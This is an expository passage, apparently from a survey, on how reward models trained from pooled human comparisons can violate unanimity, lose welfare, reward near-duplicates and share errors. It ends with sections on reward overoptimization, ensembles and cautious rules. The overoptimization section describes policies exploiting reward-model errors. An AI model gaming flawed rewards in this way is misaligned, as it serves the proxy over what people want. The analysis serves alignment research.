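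A smaller version of their construction needs only four responses. Two thirds of the annotators have the weights (1, 4), and one third have (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Score for the larger group | Score for the smaller group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.53 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c⁺ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

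Both groups prefer c⁺ to c, but they disagree about the other five pairs. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all six pairs gives weights θ of about (0.34, 0.19), which rank c above c⁺. The five disputed pairs largely determine these weights, because c⁺ and c are so similar that all weights of moderate size give nearly the same loss on that pair.

A gap of 0.002 would barely affect the language model, but the same weights can produce much larger errors on new responses. Suppose the reward model later scores two responses, e with features (0, 1) and f with features (2, 0). The larger group scores e at 4 and f at 2, and the smaller group scores them at 0 and −2. Both groups prefer e by two points, but the fitted rewards are 0.19 for e and 0.67 for f.

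The published proof mistakenly gives the larger group the weights (1, 1). With those weights, the group would prefer c to c⁺, so the preference for c⁺ would not be unanimous. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out the error in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* and note that the theorem holds once the weights are corrected. In the example above, any weights (1, k) with k greater than 2 work.

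### Why training gives up the agreement

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains the mechanism using an example with a single annotator, whose weights are (0.5, 1). The three responses are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers a to c and c to b. In this example, training may only use weights of length 1, meaning that θ₁² + θ₂² = 1.

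| Comparison | Loss with the annotator's own direction, (0.447, 0.894) | Loss with the best direction, (0.998, 0.055) |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The best direction gives c a reward of −0.094 and b a reward of 0, which reverses the annotator's preference. Misranking this pair adds only 0.07 to the loss, while pointing the weights almost straight at a reduces the loss on the other two pairs by 0.40. Because the length of the weight vector is limited, training uses it where it reduces the loss most, mainly on comparisons between very different responses or in directions that come up often.

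Without the limit, the conflict disappears. The weights (50, 100) point in the same direction as the annotator's, rank all three responses correctly, and have a total loss of about 0.007.

Disagreement among annotators can create a similar limit. If two thirds prefer a to b and one third prefer b to a, the average loss on that pair is lowest, at 0.64, when a's reward is 0.69 higher. A gap of 5 would raise the loss to 1.67, because the model would assign almost no probability to the minority's preference. Large reward gaps therefore increase the loss on disputed pairs, and if those pairs cover every direction in the feature space, large weights in any direction will increase the loss. In the four-response example, large enough weights in the right direction would rank c⁺ and c correctly with almost no loss on that pair, but the loss on the other five pairs would be very high.

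This pressure can't reverse a unanimous preference if the features let the model produce any set of reward differences between the responses. A linear model with two features can do this for three responses that don't lie on a line, so the Borda result applies again. In general, a linear model can do this for up to one more response than it has features, barring coincidences such as three responses on a line. Developers train reward models on far more responses than that.

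### Richer models and principles as voters

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that replacing the linear model with a more flexible one doesn't guarantee unanimity if the developer fixes the model's flexibility before seeing the data. For any fixed degree, there is a data set with three annotators on which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. The result assumes a loss function that is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, such as the Bradley–Terry loss.

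The paper treats written principles as voters, so its construction can be read as a conflict between two principles. Suppose the first feature measures helpfulness and the second harmlessness, and helpfulness has two thirds of the votes. The construction places most of the responses along lines where each extra point of helpfulness comes with two fewer points of harmlessness, so their total falls by one. A model can therefore match the rewards that suit the majority by giving higher rewards to lower totals.

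These lines contain enough responses that no other polynomial of the same degree fits as well. The construction then adds a response slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless than an existing one. Its total is higher, so the fitted model gives it a lower reward, even though it is better under both principles.

This takes 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A developer who saw the data first could choose a degree high enough to give every response its own reward, but such a model might assign erratic rewards to new responses.

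A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above 1, if their parameters stay within a suitable finite range. It uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and about 1.5 million for a width of 100, although smaller examples may exist. The paper conjectures that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

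One reason to treat principles as voters is that the Pareto condition applies only when voters are unanimous, which is more likely when there are few of them. If each of five annotators independently prefers response a with probability 0.9, all five prefer it 59 per cent of the time. With fifty annotators, that falls to 0.5 per cent, so the condition rarely applies. A developer with three principles will often find that all three favour the same response. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on comparisons guided by written principles, is the best-known system of this kind.

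Treating principles as linear functions of the features is a simplification based on the hypothesis that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in their feature space. In its original work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic reported greater harmlessness than ordinary training on human feedback had achieved at the same level of helpfulness. This is encouraging, but the results are averages for a whole policy, and they can improve while the reward model still misorders some pairs on which the principles agree.

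### Better features can expose conflicts

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines what happens as a reward model's features become more detailed. It compares the model's loss with the lowest loss achievable by a predictor that knows how often annotators prefer each response to every other. The difference has two parts. Embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses people judge differently. Agreement cost arises when no single reward per response can match the preferences the features do capture.

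In the paper's example, three responses form a majority cycle, with two-to-one majorities for the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. If the model's only feature has the same value for the first and third responses, the model must give them equal rewards, so it predicts an even split where the true split is two to one. Adding a second feature lets the model distinguish all three responses, but its rewards still can't match all three preferences. Each two-to-one preference requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, while the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero.

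In this example, adding the second feature turns embedding loss into agreement cost without changing the total. With either set of features, the model does best by giving all three responses equal rewards, which makes its loss about 0.057 per pair higher than the ideal predictor's.

Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot conversations. Embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the researchers added detail, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They found the same pattern for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

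A model that can ignore additional features can always match its earlier loss, so more detail can't raise the lowest achievable total when data is unlimited, fitting is exact and the rewards are unrestricted. Any rise in the total has to come from limits on the data, the fitting or the rewards allowed.

A higher agreement cost also does not mean more violations of unanimity. Even when preferences contain many cycles, training follows the Borda order and respects unanimity if the features distinguish every response, the model can set each reward freely, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. The trained model still predicts poorly how people split on disputed pairs. Some methods, such as Nash learning, avoid that problem by not requiring one reward per response.

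### How often it happens

The theorems show that a bad data set exists for each type of model, but not how often real data resemble it. In the constructed data sets, each response's position is carefully chosen, the annotators disagree about almost everything, and the two responses they all rank the same way are very close together.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear model reverses people's preferences. They used rankings that Google DeepMind collected for the Habermas Machine, which uses a language model to write statements for groups deliberating on a topic. In each of the 2,710 rounds, five people ranked four statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 rounds and used a general-purpose text encoder to turn each statement, together with its question, into 768 features. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 per cent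 of the majority preferences that weren't unanimous.

The reported figures imply that preferences were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs. With six pairs in each round, that is roughly 750 pairs, and the model reversed about 17 of them.

The number of features made a large difference. With the 768 features compressed to 150, the model reversed 8.34 per cent of the unanimous preferences. Each round has three independent reward differences, so 768 features are normally enough to fit any rewards for up to 256 rounds. Beyond that, the rounds have to share weights.

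These rates may not hold for the reward models that companies deploy. Companies can train the language model that produces the features, which gives the reward model more freedom to fit its training data. But they also use the reward model on new responses, and fitting the training data well doesn't guarantee a good fit there.

The test may also have made Bradley–Terry fitting look worse than it is. The researchers kept every weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps. Limiting the weights can cause reversals on its own, as the single-annotator example shows, and stopping early can keep the model from reaching its best fit.

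### Rules based on majorities

One repair is to change the loss so that, for each pair of responses, it penalises the model only for disagreeing with the majority, whatever the majority's size. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed that a loss weighted this way implements the Copeland rule if every response has its own reward. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority.

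In the earlier derivation, replacing each share w(a, b) with 1 for a majority win and 0 for a loss turns the Borda score into the Copeland score. The Copeland score also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every response that b beats, so a scores higher. In the example with five annotators, A now comes first, as the majority wants.

This guarantee fails when the rewards must be linear. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can always respect unanimity if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair. Such a rule treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as a vote of 100 to 0. The proof constructs majorities that no linear reward can satisfy together, so the rule's ranking must contradict at least one of them. For any ranking the rule produces, some set of annotators would have the same majorities and be unanimous on a pair that the ranking reverses.

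Their own rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, therefore uses the unanimous pairs as well.

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by majority.
2. Allow only linear rewards that rank every unanimous pair correctly.
3. Among the responses that some allowed reward can put first, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
4. Keep that response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the list.

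Each check tests whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which standard software can do quickly. Ranking 2,000 responses could take about two million checks. The resulting ranking preserves unanimous preferences, and it matches the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can. It also puts a response first if most annotators do, and moving the winning response up in an annotator's ranking can't make it lose.

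In the four-response example, the rule ranks the responses a, b, c⁺, c. This restores the unanimous preference, but the ranking is identical to the larger group's, so it goes against the smaller group on every pair on which the groups disagree, however strongly the smaller group feels.

The rule assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward. This ensures that at least one reward remains after step 2, since any annotator's ranking respects all the unanimous pairs. If the assumption is false, there may be no allowed reward, and the rule then returns nothing. The rule also requires the majority preference for every pair and whether it is unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples, or first fitting a linear reward to each annotator's comparisons.

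The guarantee also covers only the listed responses. The weights (1, 3) rank the four responses correctly, so the rule could return those weights. For two new responses at (0, 1) and (3.5, 0), the larger group's scores are 4 and 3.5, and the smaller group's are 0 and −3.5. Both groups prefer the first response, but the weights (1, 3) rank the second higher, 3.5 to 3.

### Spreading comparisons evenly

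When unanimous comparisons are possible, a linear reward can agree with the annotators on all of them, including those between unseen responses, but only if its weights are a sum of the annotators' weights, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum again. The weights from ordinary training in the four-response example, (0.34, 0.19), are not such a sum.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that ordinary training always finds such a sum in one ideal setting. The differences between compared responses must all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and at least two annotators' weights must point in different directions. An annotator's loss then depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights. If θ reversed a unanimous preference, training could turn it towards every annotator's weights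 at once without changing its length. That would lower every annotator's loss, so θ couldn't have been the best fit.

Because of the symmetry, Bradley–Terry fitting finds the average of the annotators' directions, with each person's weights rescaled to length 1. In the four-response example, the average is about (−0.17, 0.65). It ranks c⁺ above c and e above f, as both groups want. But it also ranks b above a, which two thirds of the annotators oppose.

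The paper proves that training in this setting can go against a consistent set of majority preferences, and it questions whether following them would be better. With two groups of annotators, a rule that followed the majority would have to adopt the first group's direction if that group had 51 per cent of the votes, and switch to the second group's direction if the first group's share fell to 49 per cent.

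Reward training can still reverse a unanimous preference when the differences between compared responses cover all directions evenly but vary in length. The paper gives a counterexample in which two annotators with nearly opposite preference directions compare responses that are slightly further apart in one direction than in another. GPT-6 completed the proof, and the researchers then checked it. Developers can remove this problem by rescaling every difference to length 1 before calculating the loss. Rescaling doesn't change which response a linear annotator prefers.

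Covering the directions evenly is harder, because real responses cluster around certain topics and styles, and with hundreds of features a finite data set can only approximate even coverage. The paper suggests giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions and collecting more where necessary, but it does not specify how many comparisons would be enough.

### Linear programs with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumptions about how annotators think or which pairs they compare. They add a separate correction, called slack, to the reward of each response in the data, so the reward of response a becomes θ·x(a) + s(a), where θ·x(a) is the linear part and s(a) is the slack.

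They then find the smallest total absolute slack that puts the preferred response ahead by at least a small margin in every unanimous pair. They require the same for majority preferences. If these form cycles, they drop some, but never a unanimous one. Each weight must stay between −1 and 1. This optimization problem is a linear program, so standard software can solve it reliably. It always has a solution because slack alone can produce any ranking.

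Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it cannot put the middle one first. With θ = 1 and a slack of 1.001 added to the middle response's reward, the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2, and the middle response ranks first.

The slack is a correction stored for one particular response, and the program provides no way to calculate it for unseen responses. A developer can therefore deploy only θ, and the guarantee doesn't apply to θ alone.

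Minimising total slack may even produce poor weights. In one example, four responses have feature values of −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single annotator ranks the third response best, followed by the second, fourth and first. Minimising slack gives a slightly negative weight θ, so the linear part of the reward alone reverses four of the six pairs. A second program also penalises the linear part whenever it falls short of the required margin. It gives a positive θ that reverses only two pairs, although the total slack rises from 3.03 to 4.95.

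On the 500 rounds with all 768 features, the second program's linear part reversed 1.39 per cent of all the preferences it was meant to preserve, compared with 17.51 per cent for linear Bradley–Terry fitting. Nasipuri and colleagues highlight this reduction of 16.12 percentage points, but most of it came from pairs with a split vote, because the Bradley–Terry model already got nearly all the unanimous pairs right.

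| Rounds | Features | All violations: Bradley–Terry | All violations: second program | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 31.30% | 27.95% | 14.93% | 13.69% |
| 100 | 100 | 23.37% | 14.51% | 5.70% | 5.91% |
| 500 | 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 500 | 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 500 | 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

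The second program, however, reversed more unanimous pairs than Bradley–Terry fitting did in all four runs with 500 rounds and compressed features. This is probably because the program penalises violating a three-to-two vote as much as violating a five-to-nothing vote, while the Bradley–Terry loss counts every vote. A developer who cares most about unanimity could set a larger penalty for reversing unanimous pairs.

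Nasipuri and colleagues do not describe a test on held-out rounds. With 768 weights and about 3,000 pairs, the second program may have fitted chance patterns in the sample, so its low violation rate could rise on new statements. For a deployed model, it would be more useful to fit θ on some rounds and count how many unanimous preferences the fitted model reverses in the others.

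## Unknown scales and shared errors in learned value models

A reward model can rank every unanimous pair correctly and still be a poor guide to what people want overall. The guarantees for weighted sums assume that the system has accurate value models and a measure of how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Models fitted to pooled comparisons often meet neither assumption. Their rewards also depend on which responses the developer compared, and they impose a single ranking even when preferences form a cycle.

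### What pooled choices leave out

Suppose annotators compare responses x and y, and each chooses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to their own values. If everyone is indifferent, the responses are equally good on average and y gets half the votes. y also gets half the votes if 19.9 per cent of people prefer it by 5 points and the rest prefer x by 0.5, but y is then better on average by about 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 points. Swapping x and y in this second population leaves the votes the same but makes y worse by 0.6 points. Pooled votes can't distinguish these three populations, however many the developer collects.

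The problem comes from the shape of σ, which flattens when the difference in reward is large. Someone who prefers y by 5 points already picks it 99 per cent of the time, so doubling that preference barely changes how often they pick it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that if people differ in type, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how options rank by average reward.

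Not knowing how strong each side's preferences are can also make a policy inefficient. In the earlier example of two decisions, both sides did better when each won the decision where it had 10 points at stake instead of 1. If two equally large groups disagree in the same way over two prompts, and people always pick the response they prefer, the votes on both prompts split 50 to 50 and don't show which group should win on which prompt.

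Maximin also depends on the absolute level of each person's scores, but comparisons reveal only the differences between those scores. Adding 20 to all of one person's scores therefore changes none of their predicted choices. In the evening bookings example, it would change the second person's scores for P, Q and R from 0, 10 and 4 to 20, 30 and 24, and maximin would then pick P instead of R. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, only a fixed weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons.

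Forced choices also hide indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models people who are indifferent but must still pick a response, and proves that such data can't support decisions that depend on distinguishing indifference from strict preference. Suppose one person prefers a to b and 99 others are indifferent and pick at random. The strong Pareto condition requires a to rank above b, but b wins a vote of all 100 about 42 per cent of the time.

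### How much welfare a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a ratio called distortion to measure how much average utility a training method can lose. The ratio is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach divided by the average utility of the trained policy, taken in the worst case over all populations. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where η sets how sharply choices respond to utility.

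If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10. Noisy choices do less damage because σ is nearly straight for small differences, so votes add up in almost the same way as utilities.

The proof's construction is easy to reproduce at η = 5. About 2.5 per cent of people score response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest score a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. People's choices between any two responses then split almost evenly, but a has an average utility of 0.025 and each of the others about 0.01. With hundreds of responses, a method can only guess which one is a. The loss is large as a ratio, but the difference is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the responses are Pareto efficient, so unanimity doesn't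 rule any of them out.

Nash learning, described below, achieves the best possible bound on distortion. Standard reward training does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 at η = 5. For large η, its worst-case distortion without this penalty is at least about η, twice the best bound.

When the policy can move only a limited distance, the worst case for reward training grows exponentially with η. Suppose η = 10 and one person in a thousand scores response b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else scores c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Developers compare c 2,000 times as often as a or b, so the comparisons with c largely determine the rewards. Response b beats c about 0.10 per cent of the time and a beats c about 0.06 per cent, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the starting policy almost never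 produces c, training can't raise c's share much and instead replaces a with b, which lowers average utility from about 0.1 to 0.001.

This example requires a big mismatch between the responses people compared and those the language model usually gives. Such a mismatch is plausible because developers often reuse comparisons collected from older models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward training can be when the two sets of responses match.

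### Asking each person more than once

The developer can recover some of the missing information by knowing which answers came from the same person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each person as a vector of weights on the features of a response, scaled to length 1. It assumes that the developer can produce a pair of responses whose features differ in any chosen direction.

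Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the common scale comes from an assumption rather than from pooled votes, which can't provide one. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length assumes that nobody cares more strongly overall than anyone else.

Asking each person for only one comparison doesn't reveal how preferences are distributed. Suppose half the people in one town want long answers and half want short ones, while in another town half want formal answers and half want informal ones. Any single comparison splits both towns evenly. Two comparisons per person can tell these towns apart. Suppose one response is much longer in both comparisons, but it is slightly more formal in one and slightly less formal in the other. People in the first town pick the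 longer response both times or neither time, while people in the second pick it exactly once.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. A single question about whether one response is much better than the other is also enough, for almost any fixed meaning of "much". A developer could then use objectives that account for inequality, such as average utility minus a penalty for how much utility varies between people.

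When utilities aren't linear, a developer can repeat the same comparison with the same person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many repeats are needed to rank models by average utility. If the smallest gap between two averages is Δ, the best possible methods need a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) in the worst case. A simpler method that caps estimates at the largest possible difference needs a number proportional to 1/Δ², because capping only the high estimates biases the average downwards.

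One of their better methods gives a person who picks y on W out of d occasions the score H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. In the population where 20 per cent prefer y by 5 and 80 per cent prefer x by 0.5, the average score is about 0.00 with one comparison each, 0.04 with four and 0.17 with ten, while the true value is 0.6. It takes far fewer comparisons to get the sign right than the size, because people who prefer y by 5 so rarely pick x.

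Repeated answers from the same person are scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao report that the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their method also requires each repeated answer to be an independent draw. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably give it again, which reveals nothing about how strongly they hold it.

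Shirali and colleagues found a different source of information in comparisons where representatives of every type happen to agree. If one of five equally common types prefers y by 5 and the other four prefer x by 0.5, all five choose y about 2.0 per cent of the time and all five choose x about 0.1 per cent of the time. The odds of a unanimous vote for y rather than x are e³, or about 20 to 1, and the exponent is the sum of the five preferences (5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3). Unanimous votes therefore favour y even though four of the five types prefer x.

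Training on these votes alone recovers the average reward but discards 98 per cent of the sets of answers in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of the standard form that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every disagreement. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, they resampled the types' choices until all three agreed. Reward models trained on the results matched the true average reward on 93.9 per cent of test pairs, against 89.6 per cent for ordinary training. For language models trained directly on the comparisons, the figures were 71.7 and 67.4 per cent. Both gains were modest and required many more labels.

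### Near-duplicate responses

The set of responses isn't fixed either, because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In the earlier example with five annotators, three ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, and training gave B the highest reward. Suppose the model now produces three rewordings of B, and the annotators choose evenly among the four versions. A's Borda score rises from 1.2 to 3.0 and B's from 1.4 to only 2.9, so A now gets the highest reward, even though every annotator still ranks A, B and C as before.

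In a less artificial test, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center and estimated the reward that different political groups assign to each possible answer. Changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a fix, which Halpern and colleagues describe. Each response y gets a weight w(y), the share of the response space closer to y than to any other candidate. Training multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses and adds a small penalty on large rewards.

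If A, B and C each cover a third of the space, the four versions of B share B's third, so each has a weight of about 1/12. The weighted Borda scores, counting an option's comparison with itself as ½, are then 0.57 for A and 0.63 for B, the same as before the rewordings. The repair provably keeps rewards stable when someone adds a near-copy, if people's preferences change smoothly with distance.

The developer still has to choose the distance measure. Many text encoders place "take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" close together, even though the doses are very different. The weights also affect the result when there are no duplicates. In this example, B beats A only if C's weight is above 0.2, so a distance measure that gives C a small enough region to push its weight below 0.2 would reverse the ranking. Both A and B are efficient, so the Pareto condition doesn't determine which distance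 measure to use.

Some guarantees do not depend on the number of responses. For linear utilities, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives distortion bounds that depend on the number of features instead, so adding a duplicate response leaves the bound unchanged, even if it changes which response is chosen.

### Cycles, maximal lotteries and Nash learning

When majority preferences form a cycle, any single ranking goes against at least one majority. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses instead. The margin of y over z is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive expected margin over it.

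Suppose 30 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, another 30 per cent C, A, B, and the last 10 per cent B, A, C. Then A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of ½ and B and C ¼ each. The lottery's expected margin against A, for example, is ¼ × (−0.2) + ¼ × 0.2 = 0, because B loses to A by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.2.

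Maximal lotteries satisfy the strong Pareto condition for individual responses, meaning they never give probability to a dominated response. If a dominates b, then a does at least as well as b against every other response and beats b directly. If a lottery gave b some probability, moving that probability to a would produce a lottery that beats the original, so the original would not be maximal.

The same reasoning extends to some comparisons between lotteries. No other lottery can be at least as good as a maximal lottery for everyone, and better for someone, under every set of scores that fits their rankings. But a maximal lottery can be inefficient under people's actual scores. Suppose three people each have a different favourite, which they score at 10 points. Each scores the other two people's favourites at 0 and a compromise at 3. The compromise beats every favourite by two votes to one,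 so the maximal lottery always picks it, and each person gets 3 points. Picking one of the three favourites at random would give each person an expected 3.33 points.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that maximal lotteries can also give a response less probability when its support grows. If half of the people who rank the responses in the order B, A, C move A into first place, A beats B by 65 to 35. A's probability then falls from 0.50 to 0.44, because weakening B helps C, which beats A. The lotteries also don't represent groups in proportion to their size. With two responses and a vote of 51 to 49, the majority's response gets all the probability.

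Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to language models. It looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. Training typically approaches this policy by having the model compete with versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues' bound for this method holds regardless of the starting policy and how far the policy may move from it. The bound is on average utility, so the 49 per cent in the last example can still get nothing.

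In practice, developers also penalise the policy in Nash learning for moving away from its starting point, so a dominated response keeps some of its probability, as in standard reward training. The method usually relies on a learned model of people's preferences, and errors in that model carry over to the trained policy.

### Models that are wrong together

When several fitted models agree on a comparison, their agreement gives a developer much less reason to trust it if the models share errors, as with the ten models in the earlier example. Suppose three models each misrank a pair with probability 0.1. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each model's errors come from a cause that makes all three misrank the pair, and that the rest are independent.

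| Source of errors | All three wrong | Models disagree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 27% | 0.14% |
| Half shared | 5.0% | 14% | 5.8% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Adding more models to the middle row barely helps, because the common cause still makes all of them wrong 5 per cent of the time. The models also disagree less often as their errors become more alike, so they look more reliable even though their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

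Models trained on the same comparisons and built on the same language model are likely to share errors. If hurried annotators tend to favour long answers, every model fitted to their choices will learn to reward length, regardless of its random seed, so combining three such models counts one set of judgments three times.

Models that represent different people can also share errors. Suppose three people all prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one, but each person's fitted model overrates length enough to reverse that preference. The long answer then dominates on the fitted scores, so a rule that is Pareto-efficient on those scores would choose it even though all three people prefer the short one. Sharing a representation between groups, as SharedRep-RLHF does to help minorities with little data, reduces random errors but could make the remaining errors more alike across groups.

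### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

Training can make a reward model's rare errors common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, while optimisation concentrates on responses whose rewards are far too high. Suppose all responses deserve a reward of 0, except for one in a thousand that deserves −1. If the model gives those bad responses a reward of 5, its average error is only 0.006. Under the standard formula, the share of bad responses rises from 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent at β = 1 and to 96 per cent at β = 2.

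Averaging three models changes nothing if all of them make this mistake. If only one does, and the other two correctly give the bad responses a reward of −1, the average reward is 1 and the bad responses' share at β = 2 is 0.7 per cent. Using the lowest reward instead reduces that share to 0.01 per cent. An ensemble therefore gives good protection, but only against errors that its members don't share.

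Experiments from 2023 fit this account. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones on its judgments, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the system picked the best of n responses, the gain in the large model's score closely followed d(k − md), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and k and m are positive constants. That gain is largest at d = k/(2m) and falls to zero at d = k/m.

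Coste and colleagues used a similar set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimising either the lowest score in an ensemble or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. For best-of-n selection, this nearly eliminated the decline in true scores and improved them by up to 70 per cent. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline.

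*Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, is less encouraging. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. But even the more varied ensembles kept some faults, because all their members made similar errors. All three studies used models far smaller than current ones, so their exact figures may not carry over, but the reason ensembles fail on shared errors doesn't depend on model size.

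### What caution costs

A common cautious rule scores each option by a lower confidence bound, such as the average of the models' scores minus λ times their standard deviation. If three models score a new response 9, 6 and 3, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. With λ = 1, the new response gets about 3.6 and loses to a familiar one that all three models score at 5. If the new response deserved a 6, the rule has given up a point by choosing the familiar one. The rule also fails to correct errors that the models share, since it would subtract nothing if all three wrongly scored the new response 9.

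Like the variance penalty discussed earlier, this penalty can reverse a unanimous ranking if λ is large. With n models, the rule always preserves a unanimous ranking if λ is at most 1/√(n − 1), which is ½ for five models and ⅓ for ten.

Halpern and colleagues describe ensembles built for a different purpose, in which the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. Subtracting the spread of such an ensemble would penalise a response because people want different things. A system that serves several people should therefore fit several models for each person, calculate a lower bound for each person, and then combine the bounds.

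Even that can disadvantage people with little data. Suppose a majority and a minority have equal weight. Their estimated scores, with the majority's first, are (2, 8) for option X and (5, 3) for option Y, so X has the higher total, 10 to 8. If the majority's scores are accurate to within 0.5, and the minority's to within 4 for X but 1 for Y, the lower bounds are (1.5, 4) for X and (4.5, 2) for Y. Y now wins, 6.5 to 5.5, only because the developer knows less about how much the minority likes X. Collecting more of the minority's judgments on X would remove this penalty, whereas lowering λ would weaken the protection for everyone.

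A system can also abstain by declining to choose, asking a person, or falling back on a familiar response. If it acts only when three models agree, and their errors are independent, it abstains on 27 per cent of pairs and is wrong on about one in 700 of the pairs it decides. If half the errors are shared, it abstains half as often but is wrong on about one in 17 of the pairs it decides. Abstaining can also do harm. For example, refusing to answer a medical question may be worse for everyone than giving either of the answers the models disagree about.

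Fresh comparisons by people are a better check on shared errors, because they don't rely on the fitted models. A developer can ask the people a system serves to compare the trained policy's responses with the starting policy's, and count the prompts on which everyone prefers the starting policy's response. If that happens on none of 300 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The test takes people's time, and the developer must repeat it after further training, since the new policy may exploit different errors in the models.
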